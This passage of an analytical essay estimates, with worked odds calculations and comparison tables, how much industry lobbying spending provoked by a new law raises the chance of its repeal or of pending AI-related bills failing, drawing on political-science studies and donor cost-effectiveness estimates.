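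The same assumptions also give smaller figures for blocking. If the industry starts with an even chance of blocking a bill, raising lobbying expenditure alone by a standard deviation increases that chance to 53 percent, and raising all five measures increases it to 65 percent.

Researchers could use the disclosure reports from the study to calculate one standard deviation of lobbying expenditure in dollars. But that figure would cover an organization's total lobbying, not its lobbying on a single issue.

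### The same $10 million under different methods

Suppose opponents who already spend $10 million on repealing a law add another $10 million, and supporters don't respond. The baseline is again 5 percent.

Kang's formula already uses dollars, but Meng and Rode's result needs converting. They estimate that about $700 million of lobbying lowered the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent. That raised the odds of failure from 0.82 to 1.38, an M of 1.69. If each $10 million multiplied the odds by the same factor, M for $10 million is about 1.0075.

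| Method | Main assumption | Added chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Contest function | r is 0.5 | 1.9 points |
| 98-issue study, five measures | $10 million raises each by one standard deviation | 2.0 points |
| 98-issue study, lobbying expenditure only | $10 million raises it by one standard deviation | 0.4 points |
| Meng and Rode | Each $10 million has the same effect on the log-odds | 0.04 points |
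| Kang | Repeal works like any other energy policy | 0.015 points |

The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. The three highest depend on a guess about the effect of spending $10 million, while the two lowest come from studies that measured spending in dollars.

But the lower estimates may not apply to a state law, because both come from Congress, where $10 million is a small sum. If a dollar has ten times as much effect in a state capital, Kang's formula gives 0.03 points and Meng and Rode's result gives 0.4. That factor of ten is another guess. Comparing lobbying budgets for similar bills in Congress and in the states could improve it.

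Meng and Rode's result may also overstate lobbying's effect on repeal. They found that companies lobbied more effectively against the bill than for it, and a company seeking repeal is lobbying for a bill.

None of these methods puts the effect of $10 million above about two percentage points for a law with a 5 percent baseline. A larger estimate would require a higher baseline, a higher r or a much larger increase in spending.

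### When the government changes hands

A change in the administration's position can outweigh the effects of spending. The 98-issue study's figures for challengers are 6 percent when the administration defended existing policy and 24 percent when it didn't, which gives an M of 4.9. That is more than twice the M for moving challengers from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources. With an M of 4.9, a law that has a 5 percent chance of repeal while the administration defends it has a 21 percent chance when the administration stops.

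When an administration actively pushed for change, the effect was even larger, and defenders' chance of keeping existing policy fell from 88 to 29 percent. That drop multiplies the odds of change by about 18, which would raise a 5 percent chance of repeal to 49 percent.

One of the 98 issues concerned generic AIDS drugs for Africa. Drug companies opposed a provision to let manufacturers produce the drugs without paying a licensing fee, and the companies had more resources than the groups that supported it. Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill, but President Clinton then introduced it by executive order.

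For a state law, the governor plays a similar role, although the study's estimates come only from federal issues. Suppose the chance of reversal is 2 percent under a governor who accepts the law. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives a 27 percent chance under a governor who wants to undo it. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a governor takes office, the overall chance of reversal is 4.5 percent (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 27).

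If opponents double their lobbying and supporters respond as in the invented example, M is 1.20 under either governor and the overall chance rises to 5.2 percent. If instead the chance of a hostile governor rises from 10 to 15 percent, the overall chance rises to 5.75 percent. The five-point change in the election forecast therefore raises the overall chance more than doubling the lobbying budget does.

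Working through each possible governor separately also helps when the routes aren't independent. An analyst can combine the routes within each scenario, then average the results, weighted by each scenario's probability. Any effect of induced spending on the election belongs in the scenario probabilities.

### Netting the cost

Induced spending can raise the risk to several rules at once. The total expected loss is the sum, over all the rules, of each rule's value multiplied by the added probability that it is blocked or repealed.

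Suppose a new law is worth 100 units, and the spending it provokes adds 2 percentage points to its chance of reversal. The expected loss is 2 units. Suppose the same spending also makes each of five pending bills 3 percentage points more likely to fail, and each bill would be worth 50 units if it passed. That adds an expected loss of 5 × 50 × 0.03 = 7.5 units. The total is 9.5 units, and almost four fifths of it comes from the pending bills.

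The total is still correct if one federal statute would override several of the rules, because expected losses can be summed whether or not the events are related. A shared threat makes extreme outcomes more likely but doesn't change the average.

If the law is worth 100 units and would have had an 86 percent chance of surviving without the induced spending, its expected value is 86 units, far more than the 9.5 lost. But a law worth only 9 units, with the same chance of surviving, has an expected value of 7.7. If it provokes just as much spending, the backlash removes 0.2 units through the law itself and 7.5 through the other bills, which cancels the benefit. Supporters should therefore worry most about laws that provoke a strong reaction and achieve little.

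Several other effects belong in the calculation:

- A blocked bill may pass later. If each of the five bills would only be delayed by two years out of ten, the loss on them is 1.5 units instead of 7.5.
- A law can also serve as a model for other bills, as California's did for New York's. If passing the first law made each of the five bills 3 points more likely to pass, this would cancel the added blocking risk.
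- Supporters' response has a cost. In the invented example they spend another $3.2 million, which they could have used to promote a different bill.

An analyst also needs to avoid counting the same money twice. If opponents spend $10 million in one state, they can't also spend it on lobbying in five others, although the threat of spending might influence legislators in all of them.

### Estimates by donors and grantmakers

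People deciding where to donate have made similar conversions. *Informational Lobbying* (Lerner, 2020), a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated the cost-effectiveness of lobbying Congress for policies with large social benefits. Lerner assumed that lobbying for one policy costs between $20,000 and $10 million and raises the policy's chance of adoption by 0 to 5 percentage points.

Lerner also assumed that a policy's benefits would be between 1 and 100 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A simulation gave a median cost of $879 per DALY, with a 95 percent range from −$157,632 to almost $28 million. The negative values are for policies that turn out to do harm.

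The midpoints of Lerner's ranges are about $450,000 and 2.5 percentage points. Kang's energy companies also spent about $450,000 per policy, but Kang estimated an average effect of only 0.054 points, about one forty-sixth as large. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because Lerner proposed choosing policies that were unlikely to face organized opposition, a condition AI safety laws don't meet.

Lerner also warned against taking any numerical estimate of lobbying's effectiveness from the published research, partly because studies that find no effect may go unpublished. Animal Ask, which does research for animal advocates, reports that lobbying often succeeds but that its effectiveness is extremely difficult to measure.

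In the comments on Lerner's review, a researcher at the donor advisory group Founders Pledge objected that the model treats the amount spent and the chance of success as unrelated. The researcher recommended separate models for different situations, such as preventing the rollback of existing policies, and pointed out that opponents may quickly match any extra spending. Lerner agreed that separate models would be better.

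Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated the effect of donations on the congressional primary that Bores later lost. The calculation had four steps:

1. Bores had a 1.6 percent chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. Winning one more vote would cost about $300, so $300,000 would win 1,000 votes and raise his chance of victory by 1.6 points. That is about $190,000 per point.
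3. Early donations would be worth 2 to 2.5 times as much as later ones because they help a candidate win endorsements. This lowered the cost to about $75,000 per point on the day Bores announced his campaign and $95,000 later in 2025.
4. Donations might provoke more spending by the industry's super PAC, which would make them about 10 percent less effective. The final estimates were $85,000 and $105,000 per point.

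The fourth step is to estimate induced spending. In one scenario, Neyman expected the super PAC Leading the Future to spend about $2 million on the race. It later spent more than four times that, though nobody knows how much of it was a response to donations.

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt Neyman's model with ranges in place of single numbers. The new 50 percent range was $36,000 to $380,000 per point, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000 for donations on the first day. The cost of a vote was the most important source of uncertainty. Dickens also thought the 10 percent discount for opponents' response was too low, but had no evidence for a better figure.

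Bores's defeat is only weak evidence for or against either estimate, since Neyman had given him just a 20 percent chance of winning. The rates also apply only to small additional sums. Neyman judged super PAC money to be about a quarter as effective as early donations, so each percentage point would cost roughly $300,000. At that rate, the $19 million that groups spent supporting Bores would have raised his chance of winning by more than 60 points, which isn't credible.

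| Estimate | Outcome | Cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman | Bores wins the primary | $85,000 to $105,000 |
| Dickens | Bores wins the primary | $36,000 to $380,000 |
| Lerner, at the midpoints | Congress adopts a carefully chosen policy | About $180,000 |
| Kang | The chance that Congress enacts an average energy policy rises or falls | About $8 million |
| Meng and Rode | Waxman-Markey fails | About $54 million |

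All these estimates need a figure for the effect of money on the chance of a result. Lerner and Neyman guessed it from published research and conversations with experts, while the economists inferred it from companies' behavior. The estimates also differ in how they deal with opposition. Lerner tried to avoid it, Neyman applied a small discount for it, and Meng and Rode studied a bill with heavy spending on both sides.

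Winning a primary is also much further from changing a law than the other outcomes are. Suppose that electing an opponent of state AI rules instead of a supporter raises the chance of preemption by half a percentage point. Spending $300,000 to make that opponent one point more likely to win would then raise the chance of preemption by only 0.005 points. At that rate, one point of preemption risk would cost $60 million, even without diminishing returns.

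A numerical forecast of preemption would provide a better baseline for that route. Verbal forecasts are too vague for this. None of the three December panelists predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, but that is consistent with a probability of either 5 percent or 45 percent. An M of 1.20 would add 0.9 percentage points at 5 percent and 4.4 at 45 percent, so a reader can't tell from such a forecast how much induced spending matters.

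### Can supporters ignore the backlash?

The average effect of money is weak, so supporters of a law might ignore the spending it provokes. Lerner's review describes Paul Burstein and April Linton's analysis of 230 estimates of how political organizations affect policy. About half were statistically significant, and only about a fifth were large enough to matter in practice.

For a single valuable law with well-funded supporters, this is nearly right. The 1.4 points in the invented example are much smaller than the uncertainty about the baseline, and few people would abandon a good law over them. Supporters would usually learn more by studying the next governor's likely position than by refining their estimate of induced spending.

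But a weak average effect on one rule can add up to a large loss across many rules. In the netting example, a 3-point effect on each pending bill led to almost four times as much loss as the added risk to the law itself. The average is also a poor guide to the effect on a law whose supporters can't match the industry's spending.

### Do rare fights make averages useless?

A critic could argue the opposite, that the danger lies in rare fights in which an industry with a great deal at stake vastly outspends its opponents. An average over ordinary fights would then be a poor guide, so the estimate needs to include the rare case as a separate scenario. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of an ordinary fight, in which induced spending adds 1 percentage point of risk, and a 10 percent chance of a lopsided one, in which it adds 15. The expected added risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 points, and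 the rare case accounts for 1.5 of them.

The evidence doesn't establish that the effect in lopsided fights is as large as 15 points. In the 98-issue study, policy changed about as often when challengers had a large advantage as in more balanced fights. Meng and Rode's 13-point figure comes from one of the most expensive lobbying fights on record, but both sides spent heavily.

High stakes can even reduce the influence of lobbying. Lerner's review cites the political scientist David Lowery, who argued that researchers concentrate on large, controversial issues, where public opinion makes it hardest for lobbyists to change the result.

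Lobbying can also change many votes without changing the outcome. Gregory Caldeira and John Wright studied Senate votes on Supreme Court nominees, and Lerner's review summarizes their results. They estimated that if opponents of Robert Bork had lobbied 10 percent less in 1987, two fewer senators would have voted against him. The Senate rejected him by 58 votes to 42, so he would still have lost. They also estimated that 25 percent less lobbying against Clarence Thomas would have gained him 33 votes, but the Senate confirmed him without them.

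The probability of a lopsided fight matters as much as its effect. If that probability were 30 percent instead of 10, the expected added risk in the example would rise from 2.4 to 5.2 points. Supporters can revise their estimate of it soon after a law passes by checking whether their fundraising is keeping up with the industry's.
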